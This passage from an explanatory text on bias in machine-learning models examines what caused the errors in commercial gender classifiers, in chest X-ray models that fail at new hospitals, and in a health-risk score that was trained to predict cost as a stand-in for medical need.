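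Photo quality was one possible cause of the errors. Default camera settings favour lighter skin, and a badly exposed face gives a classifier less information. The European portraits also tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people of both skin types. On these portraits, the three classifiers got 23.8% to 36.0% of the darker-skinned women wrong and none of the lighter-skinned women. Only about 27 of the portraits showed lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could have been as high as 10%, still far below the rate for darker-skinned women.

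The audit showed that the products worked much worse for one group, and that picture quality was unlikely to be the main reason. It could not show whether that group was missing from the training data, because none of the companies disclosed what data they had used. The imbalances that Buolamwini and Gebru measured were in public test sets. They also warned that skin tone might not fully explain the errors, because darker skin could correlate with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data.

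### Changing the skin tone of a photograph

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, directly tested whether skin type explained the errors. Most of them worked at IBM, and they used IBM's service, which returns a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). They rebuilt the parliamentary test set with 1,204 portraits. The service correctly classified 82.5% of dark-skinned women, 98.5% of light-skinned women and over 99% of men of either skin type.

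Their intervention test relied on a fact about colour. Software can describe each pixel by one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cr and Cb. The colour values of skin hardly differed between people in the portraits, so almost all the variation in skin tone was in Y. To lighten or darken a face, they found the most common brightness among its skin pixels and shifted the brightness values by a fixed amount:

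Y_new = Y + δ, where δ = target brightness − original brightness

The results sometimes looked unnatural, so they also used a slower method called optimal transport. It changes the original image as little as possible while giving the skin a chosen distribution of brightness, which they took from ten other portraits.

Neither method changed the scores much. With the simple shift, lightening the skin changed the score by 0.1 or less for 86.6% of dark-skinned women, and the 95% confidence interval for the average change was −0.013 to 0.015. Darkening the skin of the 296 light-skinned women produced no new errors with the simple shift and two with optimal transport. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect on classification.

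This is a fair summary of the average, but the effect on errors was larger. Lightening the skin of dark-skinned women with optimal transport lowered their "male" score (the confidence interval for the change, −0.071 to −0.003, excludes zero). It also corrected the answer for 9 of the 212 women, or 4.2%. If it caused no new errors, that would close about a quarter of the 16-point gap with light-skinned women. Skin tone may therefore have contributed to the gap, though most of it must have had other causes.

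Muthukumar and colleagues tested the version of the service available in August 2018, after IBM had replaced the one in the original audit, so their result applies only to the errors that remained after the update. If the 2017 version had relied on skin tone and the update had fixed this, their experiment would not have detected it.

### Is hair length responsible?

Muthukumar and colleagues labelled every woman's hair as short or long and compared the accuracy of IBM's service on the two groups. They found that 29 of the 33 dark-skinned women whom the service classified as men had short hair.

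| | Share with short hair | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 72% | 75% | 92% |
| Light-skinned women | 46% | 90% | 99.5% |

Short hair was associated with more errors in both groups and was more common among dark-skinned women, but the difference in hair length is too small to explain the whole gap. These figures imply an average accuracy of about 80% for dark-skinned women and 95% for light-skinned women. If 46% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, and accuracy for each length stayed the same, their average would be about 84%, so hair length would account for about 4 of the 15 points. This estimate is rough because the implied averages are a few points below the accuracies that Muthukumar and colleagues report for the two groups as a whole.

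Muthukumar and colleagues could not change a person's hairstyle convincingly while keeping the face the same, so they cropped the hair out. Because IBM's service does not allow this, they trained new classifiers on cropped celebrity photographs. One used features from IBM's software and was right for 66.3% of dark-skinned women and 80.6% of light-skinned women. Another used features from a newer network and, at one setting, was right for 82.5% and 97.6%. The gap between the two groups was about as wide as before, so the researchers ruled out hair as the cause.

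The cropping experiment shows that a classifier can have this gap even when its images contain no hair. It doesn't show that IBM's service didn't use hair, because the experiment tested other models instead. A model given images without hair has to rely more on the rest of the face, and may then misclassify the same women for a different reason.

To find out what a classifier uses, Muthukumar and colleagues trained another small network on celebrity photographs and searched for the simplest part of each image that was enough by itself to produce the same answer. For women this was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible makeup, and for men it was the nose and forehead. They suspect that the network learned "female" from celebrities, who wear more makeup than most people, and from faces of mainly European descent. If so, the model had a shortcut (makeup) as well as a coverage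 gap (face shapes). But they did not test the shortcut by adding or removing makeup to see whether the answers changed.

### Matched synthetic faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, changed hair in synthetic faces instead of real photographs. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a face. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate each one for skin colour, hair length, gender, age and other attributes. They then fitted a linear model for each attribute, which gave a direction in the space of numbers along which that attribute changes. Moving along the raw direction for shorter hair also made faces look more masculine, so they made each direction perpendicular to the others.

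Next, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these images too, and the researchers used the ratings as the correct answers. After removing ambiguous, unrealistic and young faces, they had 5,335 images. They tested two networks of the same design, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection meant to include equal numbers of people from different racial groups.

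Some unwanted differences remained within the sets, so they estimated each attribute's effect with the others held fixed, using logistic regression:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ

Here p is the probability of an error, xⱼ is 1 if the face has attribute j and 0 otherwise, and βⱼ is the change in the log odds of an error when the face has that attribute. Gender, facial hair, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. Yet on portraits of real parliamentarians, both networks erred most on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that auditors had drawn the wrong conclusion from the real portraits because the darker-skinned women in them more often had short hair.

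### Why the two studies disagree about hair

The studies agree about skin tone but draw opposite conclusions about hair, partly because they asked different questions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that shorter hair makes errors on women more likely, while Muthukumar and colleagues found that the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women persists without hair. Both findings can be true, and the accuracies of IBM's service for short and long hair are consistent with both.

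The classifiers also differed in what they could learn from hair. The two networks in the synthetic-face study were trained and tested on images that included hair, so they could learn to associate long hair with the label "female". The classifiers for cropped faces could not. Muthukumar and colleagues also used "short hair" more broadly, applying it to 46% of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues describe almost none of these women as having short hair.

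Flaws in the synthetic faces may account for some of the rest. When the generator lengthened a man's hair, it sometimes added a beard. The beard would help a classifier recognise him as a man, which could explain why hair length seemed to make no difference for men. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated the faces for earrings, so the regression could not correct for them. A classifier that used earrings would do better on dark-skinned women in the synthetic set than in real life, which could hide part of an effect of skin colour.

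The design does not test face shape, another possible cause of the errors. Matched faces are supposed to differ only in the chosen attributes, so darkening a face should not change the shape of its lips or cheeks. The generator was also trained on photographs of mostly white people and tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces. If the real classifiers failed on face shapes that are more common among women of African descent, the synthetic set may have contained few faces with those shapes. The evidence that hair matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explains the whole gap.

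### Why a small effect of skin tone doesn't rule out a coverage gap

A lack of darker-skinned women in the training data could still cause the errors even if skin tone itself has little effect. The experiments tested only whether models use skin tone as a cue, and people who differ in skin tone also differ, on average, in other ways.

Suppose a classifier ignores skin tone and looks only at the mouth, cheeks and hair. Its training set has 10,000 women, of whom 200 have dark skin, and most of those 200 have short hair and no makeup. The classifier has seen few women who look like this, so it misclassifies many of them as men. Lightening the skin in their photographs doesn't change its predictions, because the mouth, cheeks and hair stay the same. Adding 5,000 dark-skinned women to the training set could still fix the problem, because it would add many more examples of women with short hair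 and no makeup. Muthukumar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They had hoped to build a classifier that ignores skin type and so would not need diverse training data, but they ended up calling for data that varies in ethnicity, profession, culture and economic status.

Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races. In these images, hair length points to the wrong gender, like the misleading scanner tags in the pneumonia example. Adding long-haired women with dark skin would not discourage a model from using hair length as a shortcut. The two recommendations therefore imply different results if an engineer adds dark-skinned women with long hair to one copy of the training set and light-skinned women with short hair to another, then compares the two models on dark-skinned women with short hair. None of these studies ran that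 comparison.

### Did better data close the gap?

The companies updated their products soon after the audit. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to about 4% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Without earlier scores for those two, it is hard to say how much of the other three companies' improvement was due to the audit.

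These gains are consistent with a coverage gap in the training data but don't confirm one, though they are often taken as proof. Microsoft expanded its training data and collected new images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, but it improved the classifier at the same time and published no results for the new data alone. The same problem arose with Sarkar's two repairs.

A company could also have tuned its product to the test. Buolamwini and her colleagues had not released the portraits by August 2018, but their paper gave enough detail for others to rebuild the set. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) warned in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* that companies might by then have trained on it. They also tested the products on MORPH, a large collection of police mugshots. Microsoft's product misclassified 3.7% of African American women, 1.0% of Caucasian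 women and under 1% of men in either group. Amazon's misclassified 7.1% of African American women and 2.1% of Caucasian women. These products were thus fairly accurate on different photographs too, but their error rates were still more than three times as high for African American women as for Caucasian women.

Improvement on one task may not carry over to others. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task for which auditors had publicly criticised them. It suggests that audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks that auditors examine.

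Researchers who train their own models can test the effect of data more directly. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani fine-tuned five networks on FairFace, whose training portion has 86,744 images of people from seven racial groups. Black women and Black men each made up 7% of it. All five networks still did worst on Black women, with an average accuracy of 74.9%. Training on a skewed set widened the gaps between groups, but training on roughly equal numbers from each group did not remove them.

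The number of images was also a poor guide to accuracy. The training set had 2,847 images of Middle Eastern women and 6,137 of Black women, yet the networks did better on Middle Eastern women than on any other women except Latinas. A shortage of images alone can't explain that. Middle Eastern women may have resembled women in other groups closely enough for the networks to learn from those images too. Krishnan and colleagues instead suspect differences in face shape, based on measurements of points on the face, but they did not test this by varying face shape.

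Balancing race and gender also leaves other traits unbalanced. A set with equal numbers of Black and white women may still have few Black women with short hair. The networks had also learned most of their features beforehand from other image collections, which Krishnan and colleagues did not balance. One of the five networks had first trained on a face collection that was 59.7% male, and it was more accurate on men than the otherwise similar networks that had first trained on general photographs.

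A proxy objective may also have caused some of the errors. The companies did not say whether their "gender" labels recorded identity, biological sex or appearance. If the people who labelled a training set often mistook short-haired women for men, a classifier would learn their mistakes. Detecting such mistakes would require comparing the training labels with what the people in the photographs say about themselves, which none of these experiments did.

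### Differences in face recognition

Face recognition is a different task, in which a system determines whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an evaluation of 189 recognition algorithms. False matches, in which an algorithm wrongly matches photographs of two people, were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for Caucasian ones, depending on the algorithm. They were often most common for African American women. NIST did not investigate the causes.

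Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, looked for the cause of the difference in accuracy between women and men. Training on equal numbers of each had not removed it. They noticed that women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face, so photographs show less of women's faces. When they selected photographs of women and men with the same parts of the face visible, women's higher rate of failed matches disappeared in a set of mugshots and shrank in a collection of Asian celebrities. Because the training data had not changed, this part of the difference was closer to noise in the input than to missing training cases. Women still had more false matches, which Albiero and colleagues attribute to women's faces resembling each other more than men's do.

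Experiments with synthetic faces have also produced different results for face recognition than for gender classification. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) generated 100 sets of six matched faces, one for each combination of two genders and three racial groups. They varied pose, lighting, age and expression, and asked people whether pairs of images showed the same person. Three recognition models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones, but the human ratings showed no such difference.

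This is consistent with the earlier results on skin tone, because Liang and colleagues changed race as a whole, including face shape, while the gender-classification experiments tried to change skin tone alone. Liang and colleagues' result fits the idea that models have trouble with features that vary with skin tone, but it doesn't identify those features. They tested models that were already trained, so the result also can't show whether more Black and East Asian faces in training would have removed the difference.

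## Chest X-ray models that failed at new hospitals

Several hospitals have published large collections of chest X-rays labeled with diagnoses, so researchers can train a model, retrain it with X-rays added from the hospital where it failed, and measure the effect on its errors. Most researchers who studied face classifiers could not fill suspected gaps in the training data this way, because they were testing finished products.

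### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A model trained at the NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH.

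The researchers suspected that models trained on pooled films were using the hospital as a cue. A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films, and most regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify it. Knowing the hospital also helped predict pneumonia, which appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films but only 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data.

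A model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on pooled films but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital, where recognizing the hospital can't help. This gap suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because a model trained only at Mount Sinai, whose training didn't reward telling the hospitals apart, showed a smaller gap (0.862 pooled, 0.802 and 0.717 separately). Most of Mount Sinai's films came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and their lungs may simply have looked worse.

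Zech and colleagues therefore varied only the strength of the cue. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The test films from the two hospitals had the same split as the training films.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
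|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Moving the cases to Mount Sinai raised the score, and so did moving them to the NIH, which means the models were using whichever link between hospital and pneumonia the training data contained. If the models had ignored the hospital and Mount Sinai's patients merely looked sicker, moving the cases to the NIH would have lowered the score. The loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the balanced and the most skewed training sets overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

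The natural difference in disease rates came partly from the labels. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films marked pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. A model that can identify films from Mount Sinai can therefore predict how a film was labelled as well as how ill the patient was.

### COVID-19 models that used markers and shoulders

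The early COVID-19 datasets had an extreme version of this problem. Many developers took their positive films from one source and their negative films from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive films, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Their models did well on held-out films from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from Valencia in Spain. Models trained in Valencia, where the positive and negative films came from the same region, also did badly on the rebuilt dataset.

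To find out what the models used, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. The maps often highlighted the laterality marker, a letter or token that marks the left or right side of the body. The researchers then swapped the markers between a COVID-positive X-ray and a negative one. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing the odds by about 280.

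Any pasted patch might change a model's score, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative film's score as much. Shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive films, and moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners also raised the score more than nearly all random patches did. These tests show that the models used both cues, but not how many errors the cues caused, because each reported figure comes from one or two films.

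DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out excess model capacity as the cause of the drop, because simpler models failed as badly. They tested whether different labelling explained it, since the Valencia films counted as positive when the patient had a positive laboratory test, even if the lungs looked normal. Relabelling those films by what a radiologist had seen did not eliminate the drop. But the researchers did not add Valencia films to the first training set, so unfamiliar films could still explain part of it.

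Their results also show that doing well at a new hospital does not prove a model is basing its predictions on the lungs. The difference in shoulder position appeared in both datasets, so a model could use that shortcut in both without losing accuracy. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later searched four COVID-19 datasets for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals, which suggests that careful collection can remove some cues.

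### Adding the second hospital's data

If a model fails at a new hospital because its training data lacked X-rays like the ones taken there, adding some of those X-rays should help. Compton, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When More is Less* (2023), using four public datasets (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) of 100,000 to 243,000 X-rays each. They trained one model on a single dataset and another on that dataset plus a second, then compared the two models on held-out X-rays from both datasets. They did this for all 12 ordered pairs of datasets and nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, giving 108 settings.

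The researchers scored the models by worst-group accuracy. They divided the patients in each test into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and used the model's accuracy in the group where it did worst. A model that missed most of the sick patients at one hospital therefore scored low even if it did well on everyone else. In 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%, adding films from the second hospital lowered this score, even though it made the training films more like the test films. The share rose to 51% when the researchers kept the total number of training films fixed, so some of the benefit in the other settings had come from having more films.

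The explanation that Compton and colleagues propose is that pooling creates a cue that neither hospital's data contained alone. In MIMIC, 6.82% of films are labelled with pneumonia, compared with 1.31% in the NIH data. While a model trains only on MIMIC, every film comes from the same place and the hospital can't help. Once the NIH films are added, a MIMIC film is about five times as likely to show pneumonia. If the disease looks the same at both hospitals, the best prediction combines two ratios:

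odds of disease = [P(lungs | sick) / P(lungs | healthy)] × [P(sick | hospital) / P(healthy | hospital)]

At MIMIC there are about 14 healthy patients for every sick one, so a model should diagnose pneumonia only when the signs in the lungs are at least 14 times as common among the sick as among the healthy. At the NIH the ratio is about 75 to 1. If an NIH patient with pneumonia has signs that are 30 times as common among the sick, a model trained only on MIMIC would diagnose the patient correctly. A model trained on both datasets that ignored the hospital would also be correct, because the pooled data have about 19 healthy patients for every sick one. A model that recognised that the X-ray came from the NIH would miss the disease, because it would require signs at least 75 times as common among the sick.

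That model makes fewer mistakes overall, since most NIH patients with such signs are healthy. The link between hospital and disease is as strong in the test films as in training, so it is a spurious correlation, in the sense of a cue that fails in use, only if the model moves to a third hospital, as in the Indiana tests. Compton and colleagues measured how much the cue worsens predictions for patients whose hospital suggests the wrong diagnosis.

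### Did the models use the hospital?

Compton and colleagues could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly from the internal features of every disease model, including hospitals the model had not been trained on. An 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an X-ray was enough to tell MIMIC and CheXpert from the other two datasets 99.6% of the time.

To test whether the models used the hospital as a clue to disease, the researchers sorted patients by whether a guess based on the hospital alone would be right. With MIMIC and the NIH, that means guessing that every MIMIC patient is sick and every NIH patient is healthy. The guess is right for sick MIMIC patients and healthy NIH patients, and wrong for the others. Learning more about lungs should not make a model worse on either group. But in 37 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data did harm, accuracy rose for patients where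 the guess was right and fell for those where it was wrong.

A simpler explanation is that adding a hospital with little disease lowers the share of sick patients in the training set, which could make a model less likely to diagnose disease in anyone, whichever hospital the X-ray comes from. This can be checked on healthy MIMIC patients and sick NIH patients, for whom guessing from the hospital gives the wrong answer. A model that diagnosed disease less often would miss more of the sick NIH patients but get more of the healthy MIMIC patients right. Because the healthy MIMIC patients vastly outnumber the sick NIH patients, average accuracy over all these patients would rise. It fell in most of the settings where adding a hospital did harm, which supports the explanation that the models were guessing from the hospital.

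Adding training data from a second hospital nearly always improved detection of enlarged hearts, which are easier to spot, but often worsened detection of pneumonia. Rates of both diseases differed greatly across hospitals, so a difference in rates isn't enough to cause harm. Compton and colleagues suggest that models rely more on which hospital an X-ray came from when the disease is hard to see. For most diseases, adding a hospital's data did more harm the rarer the disease was there.

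Pooling data from several hospitals can also lower accuracy when no image artefacts are involved. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied models that predict deaths from intensive-care records. Adding records from any of 11 other hospitals to one hospital's training data sometimes raised accuracy at that hospital and sometimes lowered it. They attribute this to a trade-off between having more data and having data that resemble the target less, an explanation that does not assume a shortcut. A fall in accuracy after pooling is therefore not enough to show that a model learned a shortcut.

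### What balancing did, and when it failed

If the spurious cue comes from differences in disease rates between hospitals, equalising the rates should remove it. Compton and colleagues tested this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease. In the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture 45 times, but it beat training on the first hospital alone only 33 times. In the 61 settings where the added data had helped, balancing made performance worse 26 times.

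One reason for the failures is that balancing the pneumonia rates discards training data. Raising the NIH's rate from 1.31% to 6.82% means keeping only about 20,000 of its 112,000 films without pneumonia. When the researchers held the size of the training set fixed, the share of settings in which training on two hospitals with balanced pneumonia rates did worse than training on one fell from 27% to 16%.

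The other reason is that hospital and disease can be unrelated across a dataset but still related among films that look alike. Suppose a grey patch can come from either a collapsed area of lung or one hospital's scanner. Among films with the patch, those from the other hospital are more likely to show disease, so clues to the hospital still help the model predict disease. This happens only if the film's origin is somewhat uncertain. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (collapsed lung), where the model's features identified the hospital 93% of the time, compared with 99% for other diseases. The lower figure fits the theory, but it comes from only one disease.

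The 45 improvements are also weaker evidence for a shortcut than they seem, because Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing helps with rare classes too. Discarding healthy patients raises the overall disease rate, which makes a model more likely to predict the disease at either hospital. Zech and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the overall rate at 5% in all five of their training sets.

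### When better models do worse

All these tests began with a suspected cue. Researchers can now also look for signs of a shortcut without suspecting a particular cue, by comparing many models trained on the same task. When they plot each model's accuracy in its original setting against its accuracy in a new one, the points usually lie close to a rising line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Some have taken this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that gained accuracy in its original setting from a shortcut should lose accuracy elsewhere.

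Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line is often an average over very different cases. In an invented example of this, four models each read 100 films from a new hospital: 60 are ordinary, 20 are so unclear that every model does badly, and 20 carry a cue that points to the wrong answer. The last column gives the correlation between each model's accuracy at its original hospital and the number of films it gets right at the new one.

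| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at home | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | |
| 60 ordinary films | 36 | 42 | 48 | 54 | 1.00 |
| 20 unclear films | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.00 |
| 20 films with a misleading cue | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | −1.00 |
| All 100 films | 55 | 56 | 58 | 61 | 0.98 |

Model D is the best choice overall but the worst for the 20 patients with the misleading cue. Unclear films don't produce a falling line because all the models fail on them about equally.

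With real films nobody knows which group a film belongs to, so Salaudeen and colleagues search for the group with a method called OODSelect. They train hundreds or thousands of models that differ in design, starting weights and settings, and record which new films each one gets right. The search gives film j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(accuracy at home, accuracy on the selected films) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

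The second term keeps the selection close to a chosen size S. The researchers repeat the search for different sizes and recommend the largest group whose correlation is −0.3 or lower. Before calculating correlations, they apply a probit transform, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four datasets to tell films with any abnormal finding from films with none, and tested them on 71,433 MIMIC films. They did the same for tissue slides, online comments, wildlife photographs and two sets of everyday objects. The table shows the largest group of cases found in each. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. The last column gives the ordinary correlation for an equally large group of the cases that most models got wrong.

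| New setting | Share of cases selected | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected | Correlation, hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Object photographs | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
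| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife photographs | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Object sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The X-ray and comment results are the strongest. The correlation was −0.99 for the 30,000 selected X-rays and 0.26 for the 30,000 hardest. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions hold with rank correlations, but the sign flips for hospital 5 and the sketches, so a few unusual models may be responsible for those two results. For the object photographs, the selected cases barely differ from the hardest ones.

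The researchers compared OODSelect's choices with the hardest X-rays to show that the search wasn't just collecting difficult films. The comparison mostly supports this, but the 7,500 hardest X-rays also had a correlation of −0.44, which passes the researchers' own threshold for a falling line. The 7,500 that OODSelect chose had a correlation of −0.98.

A falling line shows only a tendency across models, and a selected group can include many films that have nothing to do with a shortcut, so the percentages are easy to misread. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of Salaudeen's co-authors, suggested in an MIT EECS news article, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of new data, but a falling line alone doesn't establish that. In the four-model example, a group could contain the 20 misleading films,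 the 20 unclear ones and half of the ordinary ones. The models get 37, 35, 34 and 34 of these 70 films right, a correlation of −0.91, although only 20 films carry the cue and the best model at home gets just three fewer right than the worst.

### Could the search find such cases by chance?

A search through 71,433 films has an enormous number of groups to choose from, and in some of them accuracy will fall as accuracy at home rises, purely by luck. Even if correctness on each film were unrelated to accuracy at home, a single film would typically show a chance correlation of around 0.03, positive or negative, across about 1,000 models. Grouping thousands of films whose chance correlations are negative would produce a strongly falling line for those models.

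A pattern that came from luck with particular models would not appear in new ones, so the main check is to test the selected films on models that were not used in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues selected films using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20% and reported correlations only for the remaining 20%. For X-rays, they also selected films with some families of network and tested on others, which changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion. Random groups of the same size still showed a rising line, and groups of different sizes, selected separately, shared more films than chance would predict. Luck with particular models is therefore unlikely to explain the large X-ray groups. However, the test models were evaluated on the same films, so the check doesn't show that the pattern would recur in new patients from the same hospital.

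A real pattern may also have a cause other than a shortcut. Suppose the 20 misleading films in the example had no cue but were mislabelled. A model that reads films better would then disagree with the wrong labels more often. If the models read these films as well as those at home, they would score 6, 5, 4 and 3 out of 20 against the wrong labels, and the correlation would again be −1. New models would repeat the pattern, and most models would fail on these films even though the films were clear. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) also link the breakdown of the usual line to noisy data combined with irrelevant features in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

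One result is some evidence against wrong labels as the cause. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text and had no specific training for these tasks. The models that did better on the home X-rays also did better on the selected ones, with a correlation of 0.94. If the selected X-rays had wrong labels, any model that reads X-rays better should have done worse on them. But the researchers warn that these models may already have seen the public datasets, and a general tendency to report findings could raise or lower a model's score on both sets.

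The patients' records offer a partial clue to what the X-ray models got wrong. Films labelled "pleural other", a category for conditions of the lining around the lungs, made up 61% of the MIMIC films and 68% of the selected ones, while the share with no finding was almost the same in both. These figures describe the selected patients but don't identify a cue the models used. Salaudeen and colleagues did not run either of two checks that could separate a shortcut from bad labels: having radiologists reread a sample of the selected films, or altering a suspected cue in them, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

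## A health-risk score trained to predict cost

Researchers in the X-ray studies could seldom test whether the labels caused the errors, because most public collections had only one set of labels. Hospital records contain several possible labels for the same patient, including bills, diagnoses and blood tests. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used such records to trace the errors of a commercial health-risk score to the label its developers had chosen.

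Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to decide who should get it. The score in this case came from a model that predicted how much each patient would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need.

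### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

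At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse test results than White patients with the same score. For example, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

Any of the three causes could have produced these results. The training data might have included too few Black patients, or the model might have relied on a cue, such as visits to specialists, that indicates illness in White patients but is less informative for Black patients. Auditors of commercial face classifiers could not tell such causes apart, but Obermeyer and colleagues also knew what the developers had trained the model to predict.

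### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The training label was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. To check the score against it, the researchers compared the average outcome Y of Black and White patients with the same score R:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

When this equation holds, the score is equally well calibrated for both groups. It roughly held when Y was cost. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The equation did not hold when Y was the number of chronic conditions.

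Both results are possible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 for patients with the same specific conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor access to transport, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

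Suppose that each condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly cost, and that Black patients cost $1,800 less than White patients with the same number of conditions. A White patient with four conditions then costs $8,000, while a Black patient with four costs $6,200. Black patients who cost $8,000 have 4.9 conditions on average, so even a score that predicted cost perfectly would rate them the same as White patients with four.

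This pattern matches World C, the pneumonia example with prescriptions as labels. If the cost model had lacked Black patients in training, or had used a cue that failed for them, it should have predicted their costs badly. The calibration results show no sign of this, but they can't rule it out because calibration compares only averages. A model that gave every Black patient the average cost for Black patients would be calibrated but useless for choosing among them. A shortage of training cases could have made the score less precise in this way, but it isn't needed to explain the gap in health.

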